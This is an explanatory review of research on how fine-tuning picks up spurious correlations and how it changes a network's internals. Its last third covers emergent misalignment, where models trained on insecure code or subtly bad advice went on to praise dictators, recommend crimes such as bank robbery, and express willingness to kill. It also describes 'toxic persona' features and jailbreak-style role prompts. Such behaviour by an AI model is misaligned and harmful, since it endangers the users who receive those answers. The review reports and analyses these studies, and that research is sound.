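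The models may have learned the keyword and date features even though their results stayed stable. Shuieh and colleagues tested whether the answers were correct, not whether the models had started to insert unnecessary dates, which a model could do without losing accuracy. The feature-strength experiments tested directly which feature a model had learned, and DPO and SFT led models to favor the same feature in every pair with a clear difference in strength. Which feature a model learns may therefore depend less on the training method than Shuieh and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest.

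### Larger models

The evidence on how model size affects robustness is limited and mixed. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall, but call the evidence inconclusive. After SFT on the "no answer" data, larger models lost more accuracy, with drops of 32 points at 3 billion parameters, 35 at 8 billion and 40 at 70 billion. After DPO, accuracy did not change in the smallest model, but fell by 6.3 points in the middle one and 1.5 in the largest.

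In the feature-strength experiments, the ranking of features changed slowly with model size. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rankings for fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B correlated strongly with those for fine-tuned versions of four other models with 7 to 32 billion weights (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92). The correlation was lowest for the largest model. In a separate test on Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger. Harmfulness gained the most, while lying and sycophancy remained relatively weak.

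A larger model may represent abstract features more clearly, which would make them easier to learn from a few examples. It may also learn a misleading pattern faster, as the SFT results on the "no answer" data suggest. To separate these effects, researchers would need to plant the same correlations in models of many sizes and give them comparable amounts of training. None of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

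### From controlled rates to real datasets

If two training runs differ only in the share of examples that conflict with the planted correlation, a difference in results that persists across repeated runs must come from that share. Experiments with planted correlations can therefore show that a correlation in the data causes a model's errors, and how those errors change as the correlation becomes more reliable. The same reasoning applies to the complexity of the artificial features, which the experimenters set, but not to extractability in language models, which they measured.

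These experiments cannot show how often developers' data contains such a correlation. Researchers plant dates, symbols and random strings because these are easy to control, and they choose the rates to cover a wide range. By contrast, the finding that 10% of word-overlap examples contradicted BERT's shortcut comes from a dataset that nobody built to contain one. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need similar counts from many ordinary datasets and tests of the models developers train on them.

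## Comparisons of a network's internals before and after fine-tuning

Researchers compare a network part by part before and after fine-tuning to investigate whether gradient descent built new mechanisms for the training task or connected mechanisms from pretraining to the output differently. Either change could make a model classify a bird photo by its background instead of by the bird. If fine-tuning mostly reuses old mechanisms, a shortcut is likely to be an existing feature with a stronger connection to the output, and the model may still represent the core feature, in this case the bird, even when its output doesn't depend on it.

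### A circuit that survives fine-tuning

A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, uses to keep track of objects. Each prompt described seven objects in seven boxes, with phrases such as "the apple is in Box F", and ended with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box. LLaMA-7B named the right object in 66% of prompts, compared with 14% by chance. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%.

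Prakash and colleagues concentrated their search on attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They replaced the signal between two heads with the signal from a prompt about random boxes and objects, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They kept the heads with the largest effects and removed the redundant ones, which left 72. When they replaced the output of each head outside this set with its average, the model still scored 66%.

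The circuit finds the object mainly by its position in the list. Suppose one prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. A second prompt lists other objects in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C, the third. When the researchers copied the activations of certain heads from the second run into the first, the model tended to answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt. These heads pass a position to the end of the prompt, where other heads use it to retrieve the object's name.

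The same 72 heads performed the same roles in all the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit works better after arithmetic training, but on its own it accounts for less than half of the 16-point gain. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the additional heads had the same functions.

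To find the source of the improvement, the researchers gave the same prompt to LLaMA-7B and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying only the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a difference in activations, because it shows that changing those heads' outputs changes the answers. It also means that the two models still encode the information in compatible ways. However, the study covers only one task, which the models were not trained on, and arithmetic training would not particularly favor a new method for tracking the contents of boxes.

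### Counting the wrong letter

Reusing what a model learned in pretraining can also produce a shortcut. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, pretrained small language models on strings from an artificial grammar. One pretraining task was to count how often a given letter occurs, and in most examples that letter was "a". They then fine-tuned the models to count "b", using strings in which b's outnumbered a's by a constant q. A model could fit this data by learning to count b's, or by counting a's as before and adding q.

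In the grammar experiments q was 1, but a value of 3 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| String | Number of a's | Number of b's (right answer) | Shortcut's answer (a's plus 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| abbcbabb (training) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| bcbcb (training) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| aaaabc (new) | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| bbcbbbb (new) | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The shortcut's error equals q minus the true difference between the two counts. This error is zero on every training string, so minimizing the loss does not require counting b's. On a new string, the shortcut is right only if the b's outnumber the a's by exactly three.

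Jain and colleagues varied the share of pretraining counting examples that involved counting b's (0.1%, 10% or 30%) and the share of fine-tuning strings with the constant difference, from none to all. At 0.1%, the models generally did well only on strings where the shortcut works. They learned to count b's only if some fine-tuning strings lacked the constant difference and the learning rate was high enough. At 10% and 30%, the models learned to count b's correctly even when most fine-tuning strings had the constant difference, as long as some did not. This agrees with the extractability rule of Lovering and colleagues.

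### Wrappers

Jain and colleagues call the small transformation that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". For example, if f is the pretrained ability to count a's, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g could be "add 3" and f is still intact. They tested this idea by pruning, probing and retraining.

In the pruning test, the researchers searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the model's ability to count a's. In models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and correspondingly reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Some recovery was expected because the search selects neurons for this effect. The small number of neurons needed is better evidence that the wrapper is small.

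They also trained linear probes after each block of layers to predict the number of a's, and tested them on strings without the constant difference so that the probes could not infer the number of a's from the number of b's. In most settings, the probes did about as well as before fine-tuning. The probes did clearly worse only in models that had little training with b's and were trained at the higher learning rate. Like the kernel account, the wrapper account therefore fits gentle fine-tuning best.

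Finally, the models were trained to count a's again. Where pretraining had included enough practice with b's, the ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had originally learned to count b's instead of a's. The control also needed the higher learning rate. This is some evidence that the original ability had survived, but the evidence is weakest in the shortcut case, which matters most for spurious associations.

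Jain and colleagues also compiled a counting program directly into a network's weights, which made its attention patterns readable and the wrapper easier to see. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, the network still attended to the a's when its task was to count b's. The pattern changed only when the learning rate was higher and the training strings had no constant difference between the number of a's and the number of b's.

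They also tried to remove a skill from models that wrote short children's stories, by fine-tuning them not to use plot twists. Two of the resulting models used twists in 12% of stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, these two reached 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44%. The two models' weights had therefore retained at least some of the skill, even though fine-tuning had largely removed twists from their stories.

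However, removing a wrapper does not fix a model's reliance on a shortcut. In the counting experiment, pruning the wrapper returns the model to counting a's. A model that was rarely trained to count b's has no hidden ability to do so that pruning could uncover.

### Separating the two contributions in larger models

Searching a model with billions of weights for individual wrapper neurons is harder. A method from Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, avoids the search. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of activations x. For a fine-tuned model, they write this as

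x_next = x + P(x) + [F(x) − P(x)],

where F is the fine-tuned layer and P is the same layer of the pretrained model. The term in brackets is the contribution of fine-tuning at that layer. The equation holds for any fine-tuned transformer, simply because P(x) cancels, so the decomposition itself is no evidence for wrappers.

Multiplying the bracketed term by a factor is more informative. A factor of 0 leaves the pretrained layers, and a factor of 1 gives the fine-tuned model. In Llama 2 13B, a factor of 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the fine-tuning data strongly represented such beliefs. Rescaling also improved accuracy by up to 5% on some tasks in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

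Some effects of fine-tuning in larger models can therefore be amplified without further training, as one would expect if fine-tuning added to existing computations without replacing them. But the factor applies to every layer at once, so the experiment does not test whether the addition is confined to a few neurons, as it was in the counting models.

### Similar activations, different sparse features

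Another way to look for new machinery is to compare the activations directly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer language model, separately on four tasks, with 2,000 training examples for each task except tool calls, which had 50. Chopra then measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, where 1 again means the same direction. He repeated the comparison after passing both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model.

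| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations look almost unchanged, while the sparse features differ considerably, especially in the later layer. This is partly because a cosine similarity of 0.96 still leaves room for a perpendicular component 28% as long as the vector itself. A large component that all inputs share can also hide changes in smaller ones. Suppose the activations are (10, 1, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 1, 0, 1) after it, where the first entry is the same for every input. Their cosine similarity is 0.99. Without the first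 entry it is 0.5, because fine-tuning replaced one of the two active features.

Sparse autoencoders can also exaggerate a change. The ones Chopra used set a feature to zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop in the input from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the feature off completely, even though the network's later layers may hardly respond to the difference. The true size of the change probably lies between the two measurements.

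To find which features had changed, Chopra then extracted the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original model's activations along each one, and recorded which sparse features switched on or off. For each of the most disruptive directions, a language model sorted the ten most affected features into categories, using automatically generated descriptions. Several of these features had no obvious connection to the training task. After training on sentence implication, four of the ten features at layer 22 concerned computer code. After training on word problems, five of the ten at layer 7 were classed as unrelated oddities, a category that includes trivia and references to particular people or places.

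The gradient update alters the weights on every active feature, whether or not the task needs it, so it would cause some collateral change of this kind. The evidence for particular categories is much weaker, because the percentages come from lists of ten to fifty features. The analysis also compares the directions of change only with one another, not with random changes of the same size, which might switch off code features just as often.

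The mix of categories also depends on the size of the sparse autoencoder. After training on tool calls, unrelated oddities made up 42.5% of the affected features at layer 22 with an autoencoder of about 16,000 features, but only 12% with one of about 262,000. Chopra suggests that small autoencoders bundle distinct concepts together.

His claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is also doubtful. It rests on a count of 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but he got those totals by listing ten features for each of three directions at layer 7 and for one direction at layer 22. The cosine similarities in the table show no unusual effect at layer 7. Safety training changed the sparse features there slightly less than training on word problems did, and changed those at layer 22 far more.

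The method is also limited more generally because the autoencoders learned their features from the model before fine-tuning. Chopra kept them frozen, so a change in their output must come from a change in the activations. But if fine-tuning creates a new feature, a frozen autoencoder has no feature to represent it. The autoencoder may leave the new feature out of its reconstruction, or spread it over several old features that point in roughly similar directions, in which case a single useful new feature could look like scattered changes in features for code and trivia. The method is therefore better suited to tracking old features that grow or shrink, such as the "persona" features that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment, than to detecting new ones.

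### Why the amount of change is a poor guide to what matters

The parts of a network that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the parts that produce the new behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, using four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. They measured change by comparing each layer's attention patterns and representations before and after fine-tuning.

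The researchers measured each connection's importance by masking the words that the task depends on, such as "tedious" in a negative film review, and estimating how much the connection contributed to the resulting drop in the model's score for the right answer. The estimate multiplies the change in a component's input by how sensitive the score is to that input. When they set all but the 400 highest-ranked connections to zero, the model generally kept at least 90% of its performance.

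The important connections were concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention, and often in different layers. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, whatever the task. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

They checked the ranking with activation patching. Replacing the signals on the top 400 connections with those from the masked text lowered performance by 79% to 86%, while doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44% to 67%. The ranking therefore identifies connections that matter more than average, but the large effect of the random ones suggests that the rest of the network matters too.

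Some notation helps explain the gap between how much a component changes during fine-tuning and how important it is. Let a_old(x) and a_new(x) be the component's activations on input x before and after fine-tuning, x′ the masked input, and s the sensitivity of the fine-tuned model's score to those activations.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How much did the component change? | Size of a_new(x) − a_old(x) |
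| How much does the task depend on it now? | s · [a_new(x) − a_new(x′)] |
| How much did its change affect the answer? | s · [a_new(x) − a_old(x)] |

A component can be essential to the task without changing during fine-tuning, if pretraining had already made it good enough. It can also change a lot without affecting the answer, if it moves in a direction that barely affects the score. For example, if the score changes by 0.01 per unit in one direction and by 2 per unit in another, moving 5 units in the first direction changes the score by 0.05, while moving 0.5 units in the second changes it by 1.

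Li and colleagues compared the first two quantities. Only the third connects fine-tuning with the new behaviour, and Prakash and colleagues tested it more directly by patching between models. Large changes in late layers may also originate in earlier ones, because each layer receives the altered output of the layers before it. Nuti and colleagues' equation avoids this problem by comparing the old and new versions of a layer on the same input.

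Comparing whole layers can also miss changes in how components connect. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues tracked circuits through fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. They found that training mainly reorganised the connections between components and less often added or removed components.

Reusing old components for a new task can reduce a model's performance on other tasks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task, its performance on a different kind of task usually fell, and it tended to fall further when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. When they froze the shared components and fine-tuned only the rest, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried.

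The importance scores cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, because they measure only the effect of masking words that clearly express sentiment, or the passage that contains the answer. If a model also relied on the length of a review, masking "tedious" would barely change the length, so the connections that carry length would receive low scores. Researchers need to vary the spurious feature itself to locate a shortcut.

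### Which layers take up a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared networks that differed only in their training data. The spurious feature nearly always predicted the label in the skewed data but did not predict it in the clean data. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, with block 5 as the readout. They trained hybrid networks in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones. All the blocks trained at the same time so that each could adapt gradually to its neighbours.

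The results for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on a version of Waterbirds illustrate the method. In the skewed training set, 127 of every 128 clean images were replaced with versions whose background matched the bird. All error rates are for clean test images, and the two for the hybrids are derived from the contributions Tsoy and Konstantinov measured for each block.

| Blocks 0–4 learned from | Readout learned from | Errors |
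|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean images | 2.1% |
| Clean images | Skewed images | About 2% |
| Skewed images | Clean images | About 7% |
| Skewed images | Skewed images | 18.2% |

If the earlier blocks learn from clean images, training the readout on skewed ones does almost no harm, presumably because the representation contains little background information that the readout can use. The network therefore picks up the spurious feature in the blocks before the readout. If those blocks learn from skewed images, a readout trained on clean ones still removes two-thirds of the additional errors, so most of the information about the bird must survive in the representation. This is also why retraining the last layer can work as a remedy.

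Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as early layers encoding the spurious feature and late layers forgetting the core one. The readout accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in every network they fine-tuned with the AdamW optimiser on data with the stronger skew. "Forgetting" is slightly misleading for this share, since the readout mostly fails to use information that still reaches it. The rest is a loss of usable information in the representation, and nearly all of it occurred in the last two blocks before the readout.

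The first block contributed little, and the networks often encoded the spurious feature in block 3 or 4, though the location depended on the feature. When the shortcut was a small digit stamped on the corner of a photograph, the vision transformer DeiT-Ti did about 80% of the encoding in blocks 1 and 2. When the shortcut linked hair colour with gender in photographs of celebrities, all four networks did about 60% of the encoding in block 4. A network can detect a stamped digit early because it is a simple shape, while recognising gender takes more processing.

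The dataset and the architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place. The strength of the correlation and the choice of optimiser explained roughly 60% of the variation in where forgetting took place. With the stamped digit, for instance, when the correlation became stronger, the readout's share of forgetting in DeiT-Ti rose from 64% to 81% under AdamW and from 72% to 85% under ordinary gradient descent.

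Shortcuts were spread across multiple blocks. In DeiT-Ti, training only block 3 on clean images removed 49% of the additional errors caused by the stamped digit, and training only block 2 on them removed 43%. The separate effects of all six blocks add up to about 150%, so they overlap. Training any one block on skewed images and the rest on clean ones caused almost no additional errors, because the other blocks could compensate.

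The measurements helped predict how much a network would improve if the researchers changed the learning rate of particular blocks or froze all but one, but they did not predict the effect of changing weight decay. The location of a shortcut varied so much between datasets and architectures that a layer-specific remedy developed for one combination may not work on another. The method also requires a clean version of the training data, which a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is will not have.

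### Measuring reliance with probes

A measure that needed only the fine-tuned model and a small set of labelled examples would be easier to apply. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposed one. It trains one linear probe on a layer's activations to predict the task label and another to predict the spurious feature. If w_c and w_s are the weights of the two probes, the measure is

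|cos(w_c, w_s)|.

A value near 0 means the model represents the two properties along separate directions, while a high value means the directions overlap, so evidence for one property also looks like evidence for the other.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one experiment, negative reviews appeared in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples followed this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The overlap between the probes rose early in training and stayed high. In another experiment, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes could easily detect the speaker from the activations, but the overlap remained much lower. In runs with more training data, it ended below 0.01 in both models.

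The speaker experiment was meant to show that a model can encode a spurious feature without relying on it much. This fits Gemma, which was still 84.2% accurate on ordinary reviews. But Llama was 30 percentage points less accurate on ordinary reviews than on reviews with the speaker label, despite the low overlap. On a third task, where the shortcut was the number of words two sentences shared, Llama's overlap was higher but the gap was only about 15 points. Ranking Llama's two shortcuts by overlap would therefore have put the one it relied on less first.

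Singh also penalized the overlap during training. For the capital letters and the shared words, accuracy on test data without the shortcut rose by 10.0 points in each of the four combinations of task and model. These identical gains are surprising, all the runs used the same random seed, and the sentiment probes were trained on only 100 examples, so the result needs independent replication.

Low overlap between probe directions cannot rule out a shortcut. In the two-weight model, the directions would be at right angles and the overlap would be zero, yet the model can still follow the spurious feature. The angle between two probes describes how the representation arranges its features, but the model's reliance on a feature also depends on the weights it applies. Changing the spurious feature in the input, or patching its direction in the activations, would test that reliance directly.

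## Experiments in which narrow training data changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can change a language model's answers to questions that have no visible connection with the training data, whereas a classifier that mistakes a waterbird for a landbird because of the forest behind it fails on photographs much like those it trained on. The best-known case in language models is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The examples share a task, but they also resemble what a certain kind of speaker would write, and the model seems to learn to imitate that speaker as well as perform the task. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a spurious association.

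### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model praised dictators, recommended crimes and expressed a willingness to kill people.

Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (freedom from harmful intent or advice) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. On eight questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, but on 48 preregistered questions only 6% were. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore a better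 estimate of how often the effect appears on questions that weren't selected for it.

In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for the same vulnerable code for use in a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little broad misalignment. Nadaf (2026) concludes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model cannot be learning the code itself, since the code is nearly identical in both datasets and only the implied intent differs.

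### Replications

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

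OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and cannot convey a speaker's manner as a written answer can, so this result suggests that training drew on something the model already represented.

Insecure code has a much less reliable effect on other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. The largest model had 671 billion weights. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both training runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one of the two runs.

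Fine-tuning on bad advice also causes misalignment in much smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with under 1% after training on good advice. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models also became more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Their result is weaker evidence of a change in unrelated behaviour, because many of the unfinished sentences concern harm and safety, as the medical answers did.

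Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during the 40 steps of training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 without significant misalignment, but then became sharply more misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. A smaller shift may have started earlier, since this method only shows when misalignment became statistically detectable.

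### Features for a kind of speaker

A language model has to represent who is writing in order to predict text from the internet, since a villain in a novel and a careful doctor continue the same sentence differently. Wang and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment comes from these representations, which they call personas. A feature for a malicious or mocking speaker makes bad advice more probable, so strengthening it lowers the loss on a dataset of bad advice. The same feature affects answers on every subject, so the model's answers outside the training data change too. The growth equations for the two-layer encoder suggest that training would favour such a feature because it already has a strong path to the output.

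Wang and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these features by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every position in the text. Ten features caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

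The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation during fine-tuning also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

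Upward steering succeeded partly because the researchers chose the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment. Downward steering is better evidence that fine-tuning caused misalignment through these features, though a large enough subtraction could also push the activations past their original state and suppress misalignment that had another cause.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in mixed datasets. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already clearly stronger, but the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An internal change can therefore appear before any visible change in behaviour, and this may also have happened in the early checkpoints that appeared safe in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

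The change was also easy to reverse. After 35 steps of further training on secure code, almost none of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code. The broad behaviour can therefore fade while part of the narrow one remains, much as Jain and colleagues' small models could lose a behaviour but keep the underlying ability.

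Besides strengthening one persona, training on harmful data may degrade the model's ability to keep its personas distinct, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes.

### Tracing the features to documents

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models, then examined what kind of text the features come from. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the field. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were stronger in the misaligned models, while features for refusal and the assistant's own identity were weaker.

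About 30 strongly changed features per model were chosen for steering because their descriptions were suggestive, and a fifth of them caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The most effective single feature made 25% of answers misaligned in Llama 3.1 8B and 16% in Qwen2.5 7B, less than the most harmful fine-tuning did. Steering features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changed features had almost no effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough to cause misalignment.

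Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered their misalignment rate to about 1%. Adding an assistant-identity feature to a Llama model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. A feature's ability to produce a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning used that feature. The size of a feature's change also did not predict its effect under steering, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

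Vetter and colleagues traced the features by measuring how strongly each one responded to a million web documents. The documents that produced the strongest responses included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and domination, and mocking opinion pieces. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents show what the features respond to, but not necessarily what the models learned them from.

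The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. A language model wrote a user prompt for each document, and another removed web clutter while preserving the human author's content and tone. For comparison, a model wrote new question-and-answer pairs, using the same documents only as inspiration. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 pairs at the higher learning rate.

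| Training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents as answers | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the same documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. They also made many answers incoherent (73% in Gemma 2 and 32% in Gemma 3), and the grading does not count incoherent answers as misaligned. With 500 documents and a learning rate ten times lower, Gemma 3 stayed coherent and only 0.8% of its answers were misaligned. But the synthetic pairs also had little effect at that learning rate, with 2.1% of answers misaligned. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result comes from human text failing to teach a persona, and how much from its tendency to stop the model answering like an assistant.

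Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona from pretraining to the role of assistant, rather than creating a new one. This would explain why the synthetic pairs worked better than the human documents, since their answers look like things an assistant might write. The human documents also came with prompts, so a question-and-answer format alone is not sufficient. It is still unknown whether they lacked the right answer structure or some property of machine-written prose. Wang and colleagues similarly found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

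### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

These studies identified their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate feature from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether fine-tuning depended on it.

The extraction changes who is supposed to be speaking while keeping the words fixed. The model first writes a reply to a question under neutral instructions. It then processes that same reply twice, once after a description of the writer as someone who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and once after a description of a careful and helpful writer. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations over the reply in the two cases, the difference is

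δ = h⁺ − h⁻.

Because the reply is identical, δ reflects only what the model had read about the reply's author. Nadaf collected these differences across 24 layers for 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code), and kept the four main directions for each field.

The persona directions found in the four fields overlapped substantially. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, the average overlap between fields was 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random subspaces. High overlap is not unique to persona, because directions for writing style scored 0.801 and directions for topic 0.455 by the same method. It is more useful to compare the shared persona directions with the shared style directions. These overlapped by only 0.182, so the persona subspace mostly represents something other than style.

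### The first training step

Nadaf next asked whether the very first step of fine-tuning already favours misaligned answers. For each of a set of unrelated questions, he took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and defined the preference

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer).

The Adam optimiser's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, so its direction is u = −sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the training data. To first order, the step changes M by η(∇M · u), where η is the learning rate. The table shows the cosine between ∇M and u. A positive cosine means that the step makes misaligned answers relatively more likely.

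| Source of the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code, educational framing | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |

A step on insecure code favours misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with the educational framing. The difference was positive in 69% of 75 groups of questions and was about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. Since the code is identical, the difference must come from the framing. But ordinary chat pushes M further than insecure code does, so a high cosine alone does not indicate harmful data. Nadaf could not explain the large shared effect.

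The first training step predicted which questions would shift most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 up to step 375. This pattern was complete by step 20. However, the first step on one dataset predicted the shifts from training on the other nearly as well, so the prediction mostly reflects how easily each question's answers shift. The measurement also doesn't use the persona subspace, so it shows that framing matters from the start but not that the subspace is the reason.

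Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the fine-tuned models' actual answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The educational control that defined the original finding therefore did not produce the expected drop in misalignment in this model. This may be because the model is too small, since Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect of insecure code only above 200 billion weights.

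### Removing and adding the subspace

The strongest evidence comes from interventions on models trained on bad advice, where the effect was large. During fine-tuning, Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations at three middle layers. If the columns of Q are the subspace's perpendicular unit directions, the operation replaces the activations h with

h − QQᵀh,

which sets at most four of 5,120 dimensions to zero. He stopped the removal before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without access to the subspace.

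| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary training |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | 27.5% | 27.7% with ordinary training |
| Add the subspace's main direction to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random direction |
| Block the subspace in the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% without blocking |

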